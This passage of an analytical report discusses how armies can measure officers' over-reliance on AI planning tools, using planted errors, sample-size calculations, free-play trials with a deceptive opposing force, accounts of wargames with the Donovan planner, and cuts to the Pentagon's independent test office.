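A general with decades of experience may therefore catch more bad plans than a lieutenant, but even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the advice was wrong. The West Point cadets did far better. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the cadets could compare the aircraft's tail with a guide, whereas reading a mammogram takes expert judgment.

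The Pakistani group has since tested a change to the interface. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a colored traffic light. The rating was the average of three other AI models' judgments. Physicians who saw these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher (1.4 to 13.9) than those who didn't.

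This result is promising for military tools, which could display a similar light beside each plan. But the light works only if the other models detect the mistake. They may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted into otherwise good advice, but be much worse at detecting errors that AI models tend to share. If all three models used the same outdated forecast, the light beside the infrared drone would be green. A staff that had learned to rely on the light might then check less than a staff without one. Armies should therefore test such displays on errors the tool makes on its own as well as on planted ones.

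Other changes to the interface have had less effect. Researchers at Ohio State University gave 450 nursing students and 12 nurses patient cases under different conditions, including one without AI. Accurate predictions improved their judgments by 50% to 60%, but when the algorithm was most wrong, their performance fell by more than 100%. The researchers had also annotated the data relevant to each patient's condition, but the annotations made little difference even when they did not support the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. Planning software that shows its reasons in small print beneath a bold recommendation might have the same problem.

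### Choices that change the deference rate

Experimenters can ask participants for their own answer before showing them the advice, an arrangement Raees and Papangelis describe as a judge-advisor system. This shows exactly who abandoned a right answer, as in the West Point study. But a staff that has already studied the forecast and chosen the plane can reject the drone much more easily than a staff that starts from the AI's plan. Designers even use a similar step to reduce over-reliance. An exercise should therefore present advice at the same point as the real tool will. The group without advice then supplies the baseline, although it shows only how many staffs the advice misled, not which ones.

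The planted errors must also be possible to find, but not too easy. This is why the staffs in the example receive the forecast, which gives them evidence against the advice. In an experiment with 36 programmers reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote code that was correct, failed visibly or contained a silent defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the silent defects and still felt confident in their work. Some made only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

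Planning tasks should therefore include both kinds of error. For example, the drone might lack the fuel to reach the area, or the sky might be clear at takeoff with cloud due an hour later. Reporting a deference rate for each kind would be more useful than reporting one average.

Testing how staffs respond to a missing warning requires a different experiment. Suppose the software normally displays an alert when a staff chooses a sensor that won't work in the expected weather. The experimenter disables the alert without telling the staffs, lets them choose their own sensors, and counts how many notice the problem. Staffs that have never had the alert serve as the comparison group. Experience partly protected people in radiology, but it may not protect them when a warning is missing. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a later study by Mosier in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors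 of omission than inexperienced ones. An army that plants only wrong advice could therefore conclude that its senior officers are less prone to error than they are.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify. Some of this deference may be sensible, because checking takes time. Suppose it takes four minutes to check the tool's advice by reading the forecast, and sending the wrong aircraft wastes an hour. If the tool is wrong 3% of the time, a check that always catches the error saves an average of 1.8 minutes, less than the four it takes. Checking becomes worthwhile if the tool is wrong more than about 7% of the time, or if a mistake could kill people. A staff that skips the check to save time still counts as deferring, so the experimenter should vary how long checking takes and tell participants the consequences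 of a mistake.

Testing officers one at a time is cheaper than testing staffs, but it may give a different answer. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, describes NASA flight-deck experiments in an article for the Modern War Institute. When automated cues were wrong, crews followed them more often and talked less before deciding than crews with a paper checklist. More discussion might have caught the mistake. An officer tested alone has nobody to talk to, with or without the software, so individual tests would miss this effect. Recording the staff's conversation would show whether anyone mentioned the cloud and what happened next.

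Finally, the experimenter must choose what to tell participants about the tool. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked university students to imagine they were clinicians and classify tissue samples by color. Their AI assistant was wrong on 20% of samples. Students told it was "20% wrong" followed fewer of its mistakes than students told it was "80% correct". A general warning about AI errors also helped. But in the last of the three experiments, even students who received a warning made more errors than students who worked without the AI.

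An experiment on a tool already in service should give participants the same warning that real users get. If the army has not yet chosen a warning, it can test two versions, giving each to half of the staffs, and keep the one that works better.

### How many wrong recommendations an experiment needs

Suppose an army wants to know whether a new display cuts the deference rate from 18% to 8%, roughly the difference between the young public sample and the West Point cadets. The usual formula for the number of wrong-advice decisions needed in each group is:

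n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two deference rates. Using 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 8% and 18%, *n* is about 174.

Without planted errors, a tool that is wrong 3% of the time must make about 5,800 recommendations per group to produce 174 wrong ones. If the experimenter instead makes every tenth recommendation wrong, each group needs only 1,740.

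Small tests can detect only large effects. Detecting a difference like the one between 25% and 75% in the engine-fire experiment takes about 12 crews per group by the same formula, or a few more with methods suited to small samples. Showing that deference is rare also takes many trials. If a staff rejects ten planted errors out of ten, its deference rate could still be as high as about 26%. It would have to reject 29 in a row to rule out a rate of 10%, or 59 to rule out 5%.

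The formula also assumes that decisions are independent, but several decisions by the same person are not. An officer who never reads forecasts will wrongly accept the infrared drone every time, so ten of that officer's decisions contain less information than one decision from each of ten officers. To correct for this, researchers multiply the required number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of wrong recommendations each person receives and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's decisions. The table assumes a correlation of 0.2.

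| Wrong recommendations per person | Decisions needed per group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 | 174 |
| 3 | 244 | 82 |
| 10 | 488 | 49 |
| 20 | 836 | 42 |

Showing each person more errors reduces the number of people needed, but with quickly diminishing returns. With this correlation, an experiment needs at least about 35 people per group, however long they work. At a natural error rate of 3%, getting the 488 decisions in the third row would require more than 16,000 recommendations. Researchers who ignore the correlation will claim more precision than they have. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulated study of breast imaging, avoids this mistake by treating each of its 20 trainee radiologists as a cluster of related decisions.

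When staffs decide together, each staff counts as one person in the table. An exercise with 500 soldiers in a single headquarters therefore has a sample of one and cannot show whether another staff would act the same way.

### Frequent errors teach suspicion, and rare ones give little data

Planting many errors would give researchers enough cases to measure, but it also changes how people behave. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a study of drivers, describes the same problem. Reliable estimates require several repetitions, but drivers who face the same failure repeatedly become practiced at responding to it.

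Several studies have found that people are more likely to miss an automated system's errors when the system is more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still did worse than people working by hand. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched pictures for target letters while a mock AI drew boxes around the supposed targets. Participants accepted a box containing the wrong letter more often when the boxes were more accurate overall.

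The error rates in published experiments are much higher than a good planning tool's. About 3% of the plans from the best DASH 3 tool, for example, were invalid.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|
| Physicians in Pakistan, both trials | 50% |
| Radiologists, after the first 10 mammograms | 30% |
| Students classifying tissue samples | 20% |
| Students steering a ship | 12.5% |

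The ship experiment shows how the choice of error rate can influence how much people appear to rely on an aid. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked students to avoid collisions with the help of an aid that recommended turning left or right. Participants knew that the aid was reliable but not perfect. It gave the wrong direction in 4 of the 32 scenarios that required a turn. The researchers write that they chose this rate "somewhat arbitrarily", so that the students would neither ignore the aid nor rely on it too much. That suited their purpose, which was to test explanations and displays of confidence. But an error rate chosen to discourage over-reliance is a poor choice for measuring how much people over-rely on a tool.

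In the second experiment, students followed 75.3% of the right advice and 56.6% of the wrong advice. They could turn in only two directions, so a student who ignored the aid and guessed would have agreed with half of its mistakes. Interpreting the 56.6% therefore requires a comparison with students who had no aid.

These studies probably underestimate how often people would defer to a tool that rarely fails, at least if participants noticed the errors. If they noticed none, even a 50% error rate would not have made them suspicious.

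One remedy is to use many staffs and give each a single error late in the session. Each staff might receive 30 sound recommendations and then the faulty one about the infrared drone. By then it has had time to form habits and has no reason to expect a planted mistake. The experimenter counts only this decision, so whatever the staff learns from it cannot affect the result.

With this design, distinguishing 8% from 18% would take 174 staffs per group, or 348 in total. At eight officers per staff, that is 2,784 people, and a training center that hosted 20 staffs a year would need more than 17 years. Each group would work through 5,394 recommendations, nearly as many as if the experimenter had waited for natural errors. The design's advantages are that every staff receives exactly one error, at the same point, and that the experimenter knows the right answer.

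A cheaper version would test individual officers at their own screens. Testing even 348 officers may be feasible if the test is part of a course. The Ohio State team usually works with 20 to 30 participants, but recruited 462 by connecting the study to a classroom activity. Individual tests could estimate deference fairly precisely, and 15 or 20 full staffs per experimental group could then show whether discussion within a staff makes a large difference.

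Experimenters could also plant several errors if suspicion fades quickly enough between them. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers who had just seen a visible failure fixed the next silent defect in 12 of 24 cases, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If staffs return to their old habits this quickly, they might respond to a second error, 15 sound plans after the first, almost as if it were the first. Each group would then need about 105 staffs instead of 174, again with a correlation of 0.2. But 35 cases are weak evidence, and a staff that has just lost a simulated battle because of bad advice may stay wary longer than a programmer whose code failed a test. Experimenters could check how long suspicion lasts by varying the number of sound recommendations between the errors.

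Hay wants the Army to run controlled experiments during rotations at its combat training centers, such as comparing sleep-deprived units with rested ones. He argues that civilian studies cannot reproduce the fatigue and danger of combat. He is probably right, but rotations involve too few staffs to detect anything except large effects. The experiments would best suit questions where a large effect is plausible, such as whether exhausted staffs stop checking the AI's advice altogether.

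### Deceiving soldiers and damaging trust in a good tool

An experiment of this kind deceives its participants, who cannot know which advice is false and may not know that any of it is. The main argument for allowing this is that an army that never tests how its staffs handle a bad plan will find out in combat, where a mistake can kill people who never agreed to the risk. The planted error itself harms nobody if it stays inside a simulation. In a live exercise with real aircraft and ammunition, a false recommendation could cause an accident, so experimenters should plant errors there only if someone can stop the action before it becomes dangerous.

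An ethics board should approve the deception first, as the university's board did in April 2025 for the Pakistani trial. Registering the plan publicly is also good practice, because it stops researchers from changing their measures after they see the results. But the Pakistani trial's registration mentioned the deliberate errors several weeks before the trial began, so a physician who looked it up could have learned about them. An army could avoid this problem by filing a sealed plan with an outside body and publishing it after the experiment.

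Consent is harder to obtain in an army than in a university, because a captain whose colonel asks for volunteers may not feel free to refuse. Making participation compulsory would reduce volunteer bias but leave the captain no choice. One compromise is to tell everyone at the start of a year-long course that some exercises will contain deliberate mistakes in software, maps or human staff work, without saying which. People could then decline to have their data used in research. The announcement may make them more careful, as the warnings did in Vicente and Matute's experiments, but the effect would probably weaken over several months.

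To protect participants, the experimenter should also report results only for groups, and promise this beforehand. If a commander can see which officers sent the drone into the cloud, officers will treat the experiment as an examination and make checks that they would skip on an ordinary day.

In the debriefing, the experimenter should reveal that some of the advice was deliberately wrong, then go through every planted error and give the correct answer. In earlier work by Vicente and Matute, people who had used a biased AI went on making its mistakes after they stopped using it. Without the corrections, an officer could leave with a false belief they didn't have before, such as that infrared works through thick cloud.

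The opposite risk is that officers stop trusting a sound tool. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperformed human judgment. Suppose 97% of a tool's plans are good, and being fooled lowers the share of good plans that officers accept from 95% to 85% and the share of bad plans from 50% to 10%. Out of 1,000 plans, officers would reject 12 more bad ones but also 97 more good ones.

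Experimenters can limit this damage by using a made-up tool, as Vicente and Matute did when they invented both an AI and a disease. But the less the made-up tool resembles the real one, the less the experiment shows about how officers will treat the real one. If the army needs to test the real software, the experimenter should explain afterward that people, not the software, wrote the false advice, and show the officers the tool's actual record. A short session a few weeks later, with mostly sound advice, would show whether the officers had started to reject good plans.

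## Free-play trials with an opponent who attacks the AI's information

When experimenters plant an error in an AI's advice, they choose what the error is and when it appears. In war, the enemy has much of that control. An enemy who knows that a staff relies on software can feed the software false reports, set out decoys for it to find, and jam the data links that would expose the decoys. The resulting errors may arrive together, when they do the most harm, and seem to confirm one another.

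A free-play field trial lets an opposing force attack the AI's information for several days while a whole headquarters is at work. By the third night, the officers are tired, and reports from the front contradict both the software and one another. The one person who could settle which is right may be asleep or out of radio contact. A controlled experiment at a single screen reproduces almost none of these conditions.

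### How a trial would run

Suppose a division staff has to hold a river crossing for five days against an enemy with mobile missile launchers. A computer simulates the troops on both sides, but the staff works in the field with its own vehicles, tents and radios. An AI tool combines drone video, intercepted radio signals and reports from units, and recommends which launchers to strike. The red (enemy) commander may use launchers, decoys, a jammer and a captured radio at any time or not at all.

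A patient red commander might leave the tool alone until the staff depends on it. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a fictional headquarters at that point. After being right for a week, the AI urges an attack that could start a wider war, and jamming prevents the duty officer from asking troops on the ground to confirm the threat.

The red commander should not answer to the unit under test, the tool's developers or the office buying it. Controllers may have to stop red for safety, but they should record every intervention, because the limits on red in 2002 protected the American staff from its own mistakes. Bradford and Gellert, two retired colonels at the US Army War College who have taken part in several Army experiments, recommend an unscripted, well-resourced opposing force. They also want a separate group of critics to look for flaws in the experiment itself.

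Red logs where each decoy stood and when, so analysts can later check which of the AI's logged recommendations were right. Observers record who raised a doubt, whom they told and whether anybody acted on it.

As with planted errors, someone has to check that the decoys could be recognized. After the trial, a few analysts with the same data and plenty of time can try to tell the decoys from the real launchers.

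The staff's rejections of good advice matter too. Suppose the AI flags ten real launchers and ten decoys on the first day, and the staff strikes nine of the launchers and eight of the decoys. On the last day, the AI again flags ten of each, and the staff strikes five launchers and two decoys. The staff has become so suspicious that half of red's real launchers now survive, so the decoys are still helping red. The deference rate alone would show only a large improvement, from 80% to 20%.

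A staff without AI would also strike some decoys, so each staff could fight two similar battles, one with the tool and one without, to show how much difference the tool makes. Half of the staffs would use the tool in the first battle and half in the second. In free play, red may also win without attacking the tool's information, and the organizers would then learn little about deference. They can make this less likely by giving red a mission that is hard to accomplish by force alone.

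### Two wargames with an AI planner

There is little public evidence about how whole staffs handle bad advice from AI. Wilcox and Metcalf describe two American wargames from July 2025 that both used Donovan, a planning tool made by Scale AI.

The 18 July game at the Army War College was part of a course for theater army staff officers and focused on the Army's Pacific command. Donovan ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organizers at first discouraged the team from using AI because of what they had learned from an earlier game. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for a solution. The resulting plan looked valid but did not account for resource limits.

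Thirty minutes into play, the team realized the plan was flawed. Even then, one member said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the plan had anchored the team's thinking, meaning that the players kept reasoning from it. They write that this delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

This error arose naturally, so the episode usefully complements experiments with planted errors. It also shows why field trials should record how long a staff follows bad advice before rejecting it, as well as the final decision. If the team eventually dropped the plan, a count of final decisions would record a correct rejection and miss the lost half hour.

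On 1 July, officers in a basic course for Army strategists worked out American policy responses to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they evidently did not defer to it on that point. But neither the officers nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have considered.

Wilcox and Metcalf take the omission of Taiwan as evidence that such software cannot suggest possibilities missing from its data. The facilitator offered a simpler explanation, that students had been leaving Taiwan out since it stopped being a popular topic in the news. The scenario did not mention Taiwan either. No group worked without Donovan, so there is no way to tell whether the tool made any difference.

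The article does not give the number of players, the number of recommendations or the results of a team without AI, so nobody can calculate a deference rate from it. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence "anecdotal and experiential". A single remark could also be a joke, or a quick defense by the person who had typed the prompt. Neither account describes an opponent trying to corrupt the tool's information.

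Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) report in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that Donovan lacked computational and geospatial reasoning, and that procurement problems made this harder to fix. A tool that calculates supplies and distances correctly might not have produced the flawed Pacific plan. GPT-4o is also an old model. A newer one would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a staff might then check its plans less.

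### Whether trust belongs to the whole staff

The Pacific game involved a team, while most of the experiments on deference tested people one at a time. In *Fighting with Data*, an Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) argues that looking only at one person and one machine is too narrow. He draws on Edwin Hutchins's study of ship navigation, in which finding a ship's position depends on sailors, charts and instruments together, and no sailor does the whole job.

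A headquarters works in a similar way. AI takes over part of the sorting and correlating that staff sections used to do, which changes what everyone else sees and checks. Pfaff concludes that trust should depend on how well the people, tools and procedures together fit their environment.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose five officers review a flawed plan, and each would accept it 35% of the time when working alone. If they judge it independently, the staff's deference rate depends almost entirely on how the staff combines their opinions.

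| How the staff decides | Chance that it accepts the flawed plan |
|---|---|
| One objection stops the plan | 0.5% |
| The majority decides | 24% |
| One officer checks and the others follow | 35% |
| One supporter is enough to approve it | 88% |

Real officers look at the same screens and listen to one another, so they tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the first row too optimistic. An officer who notices the flaw may also stay silent, like the frigate captain who correctly identified the Iranian airliner in 1988. Testing officers one at a time could therefore overstate or understate how often their staff would accept a bad plan.

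But testing individuals is enough for some jobs. If one soldier confirms each target on a screen and nobody looks again, that soldier's deference rate is the unit's. Individual tests also help explain a staff's failures. When a staff accepts a bad plan, its officers may have missed the flaw, or they may have seen it and lost the argument. Better displays might solve the first problem but would do little about the second. Pfaff's argument is a good reason to test whole staffs as well as individuals.

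Pfaff also argues that a tool's record of accuracy can't settle whether to trust its plans. He borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, such as an enemy's intentions, which may have no right answer that anyone can recognize in advance. A plan may succeed by coincidence or fail despite being the best one available.

This is a serious problem for scoring whole plans. But most plans depend on the answers to puzzles, such as whether the object under the trees is a launcher or a decoy. In a free-play trial, experimenters can look up those answers in red's log. They can then measure how often the staff accepted false information from the AI, and they don't have to judge whether the resulting plan was good.

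Pfaff proposes measuring how well the system represents the battlefield, how plausible its explanations are, and how well it adapts to feedback, rather than measuring accuracy alone. Staffs would score these qualities in every planning cycle and watch for changes. He reports no experiment that used these measures.

Several of the measures depend on the staff's judgment, which is a weakness when an enemy is trying to deceive it. A staff fooled by the decoys would rate the tool highly until it discovered the deception. Pfaff also recommends "cognitive resonance", which compares a system's recommendations with the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. A tool that always told commanders what they expected would get a perfect score. But a good deception often works by confirming what its target already believes, so high resonance could be a warning sign in this kind of trial. Pfaff cautions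 that trust based on agreement with human experience can reinforce bias.

His opening example has the same difficulty. Software detects that some armored vehicles are oddly spaced, and soldiers suspect a feint or a hidden high-value target nearby. They have the software search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either idea. An enemy who expected this search could also fake radio traffic, and the software would then find apparent support for the soldiers' suspicions.

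*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a shorter version of the argument, compares a military system to a predator that needs to catch only enough prey to survive. The comparison works for targets that a staff misses, but less well for targets that the staff strikes by mistake, because a wrong strike can kill civilians and change the course of a war, while a predator loses little from one failed chase.

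### Who pays, who reports and what counts as success

The Air Force and the Army organized their own AI trials in 2025 and 2026 and wrote many of the public accounts. Those accounts may still be accurate, but both services had a reason to emphasize speed and leave out the bad plans that people accepted.

Reports of the same kind of event can differ widely. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a wargame in November 2025 at the Army's Command and General Staff College, whose faculty had led the Army's effort to bring AI into military education. It reports that AI increased the planners' output and helped novices apply doctrine more deeply. Wilcox and Metcalf, who argue against handing planning over to AI agents, reported a team that AI had misled. Both accounts could be right, since a tool can help novices in general and still mislead them on a particular plan. But each article's evidence suits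 its argument, and neither event seems to have had an outside examiner.

Scale AI makes Donovan, and its paper *Agentic Warfare* calls experiments with AI in wargames "weakly instrumented" and says they produce too little comparative evidence. The company is not neutral, because it wants the Pentagon to run more of these experiments and adopt more AI. Its criticism is still credible, because better comparisons could also expose problems in its own product.

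The organizers should fix the criteria for success before the trial begins. If they measure 20 unrelated outcomes and report whichever look best, a tool that makes no real difference still has about a 40% chance of appearing to help on at least one of them at the usual 5% significance level. The criteria should also make it possible for the tool to fail. For example, the army might commit to delaying the tool if staffs approve more than 20% of its recommendations to strike decoys.

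People must also be able to report a failure without harming their careers. A colonel whose staff strikes decoys for two days in front of a general may worry about promotion, and may blame the software or avoid such trials. One solution is to keep the results out of officers' evaluations. The Pacific Fleet did something similar when it held its hardest exercises after ships had earned their certificates.

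Contracts create a similar problem. If a company loses everything when its tool fails once, it will press for an easy trial. An army could instead pay the company for taking part and handing over complete logs, then give it a chance to fix the tool and try again. The decision to buy should come after the trial, but in 2026 the Army chose the main supplier for its new command network a month before the network's largest test.

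### The Pentagon's independent testers

The United States has an office for this kind of independent scrutiny, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created it in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The armed services carry out most of the testing, and DOT&E oversees it. According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, operational tests assess whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications. Tests of an AI planning tool should include checking whether staffs catch its mistakes.

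On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. News reports put the reduction at between nearly half and about three-quarters, largely because they counted different groups of staff. According to a later audit reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office had 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, and kept 30. It also kept 15 military staff, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025).

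The office has since recovered slightly. A table in GAO's report on that audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), lists positions that add up to 45 by January 2026. The land warfare group had only five, down from 19 before the cuts, and the group that assesses cyber threats had nine, down from ten.

Hegseth argued that the office's redundant work slowed the delivery of weapons and was not required by law. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

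But GAO also concluded that the office had less capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors they had to cover more programs, some outside their expertise. Breaking Defense reports that one gap was in electronic warfare, which examiners would need to understand in a trial with jamming and false signals. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

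The office oversaw 265 programs in 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some of that drop came from the Pentagon canceling or merging programs, not from the cuts. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier", a faster route for developing and fielding prototypes, according to the Office of Senator Warren, and staff feared that the services might use that route to avoid operational tests.

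It is uncertain how much harm has resulted. Warren's letter presents the increased risk of undocumented flaws as GAO's finding, but GAO attributes that judgment to the office's own staff, who had just lost most of their colleagues. A year is also a short time for flawed weapons to reach troops and fail. The loss of public information is easier to establish. Terrill (2026) confirms in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office removed all of its public reports from its website that summer.

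The office has 45 civilians for 173 programs, so it is unlikely to run long free-play trials itself. Another service, an allied army or a university could supply the examiners, as long as they can see the red team's log and publish an unfavorable result.

### Cost, secrecy and too many causes

Simulating the troops in these trials saves most of the cost of an event like Millennium Challenge, but a division staff still needs its equipment, a skilled opponent and dozens of observers. Few armies could afford more than a handful of such trials a year.

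A trial also takes time from a staff's other training, but much of that time still prepares the staff for war, because they learn to recognize decoys and false reports. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners "break" AI models in training, before using them in real operations, to learn where the software fails.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a detailed report on how red fooled the software would help a real enemy do the same. The army could publish the deference rate and the method while keeping red's tricks secret, but then outsiders could not check the result. That makes an independent examiner with access to classified information more important.

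A scientific objection to free-play trials is that too much happens at once to isolate a cause. If a staff strikes a decoy on the fourth night, the cause might be exhaustion, a jammed link, a persuasive display or one careless intelligence officer. Bradford and Gellert warn that an estimate based on one run will be "precisely wrong" and recommend repeating experiments with variations.

### A campaign of experiments

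Kass answers the last objection by recommending a campaign, his term for a combination of several kinds of experiment. He suggests emphasizing control when the expected effect is small, and realism when it is large and the question is whether it will appear in operations. By that rule, a simulator is better for comparing two versions of a warning light, and a field trial is better for finding out whether jamming and exhaustion together stop a staff from checking anything.

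For large exercises, Kass proposes a sequence called model-exercise-model. In the river example, analysts would first simulate the battle many times to find the mix of decoys and jamming that does the most damage. No people take part in these runs, so the analysts must assume a deference rate, which they can take from earlier simulator sessions. They would then hold the field trial, adjust the model to match what happened, and run it again with different choices. For instance, they could ask how the battle would have gone if the staff had recognized half of the decoys it struck.

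*A Framework for Determining the Validation of Analytical Campaigns in Defence Experimentation* (Bowden and Williams, 2013) describes how Australian analysts put this into practice in 2003, when they spent a year comparing ten combinations of mortars and artillery for the Australian Army. They began with wargames and discussions to find out which factors mattered, then used simulations and mathematical models to examine causes. The results changed several of Australia's planned defense projects. But the analysis used only one brigade plan on one set of terrain, which left doubts about how widely the results applied.

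The Australian approach of starting with a realistic setting would suit research on deference to AI. The Pacific wargame has already raised the question of whether staffs take longer to notice a flaw in the AI's plan when they see it before making their own. A simulator experiment could test this by randomly assigning staffs to see the plan before or after making their own. A field trial could then show whether any effect persists when staffs are tired and facing an opponent.

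A campaign can also connect a deference rate from the simulator to a realistic setting. In the invented figures below, the first column comes from simulator sessions with planted errors. The second shows how the AI's wrong recommendations in a field trial were spread across the four conditions.

| Condition of the staff | Deference rate in the simulator | Share of wrong advice in the field trial |
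|---|---|---|
| Rested, links working | 10% | 20% |
| Tired, links working | 20% | 30% |
| Rested, links down | 30% | 15% |
| Tired, links down | 60% | 35% |

If *Dᵢ* is the deference rate in each condition and *wᵢ* is that condition's share of the wrong advice, the predicted rate in the field is:

Predicted rate = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + w₃D₃ + w₄D₄

The rate here is 33.5%. With the same officers and software, it would have been 10% in a demonstration where every mistake reached a rested staff with working links. Much of the difference comes from the enemy, who jams the links and waits until the staff is tired to deceive it.

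The field trial can then check the prediction. Suppose six staffs each receive four wrong recommendations, 24 in total, and the simulator predicts that they will accept about eight. With so few cases, and with a correlation of 0.2 between decisions by the same staff, as before, any number from about 2 to 14 would be consistent with the prediction.

If the staffs accepted 18, the simulator sessions must have lacked something that matters in the field. Perhaps red's decoys were more convincing than the planted errors, or officers were afraid to hold up a strike while their commander was waiting. The experimenters could add one of these to the next simulator session and see whether the deference rate rises. If the staffs accepted nine, the army would have some reason to rely on the simulator's rates, though the check would be weak until more staffs had gone through the trial.
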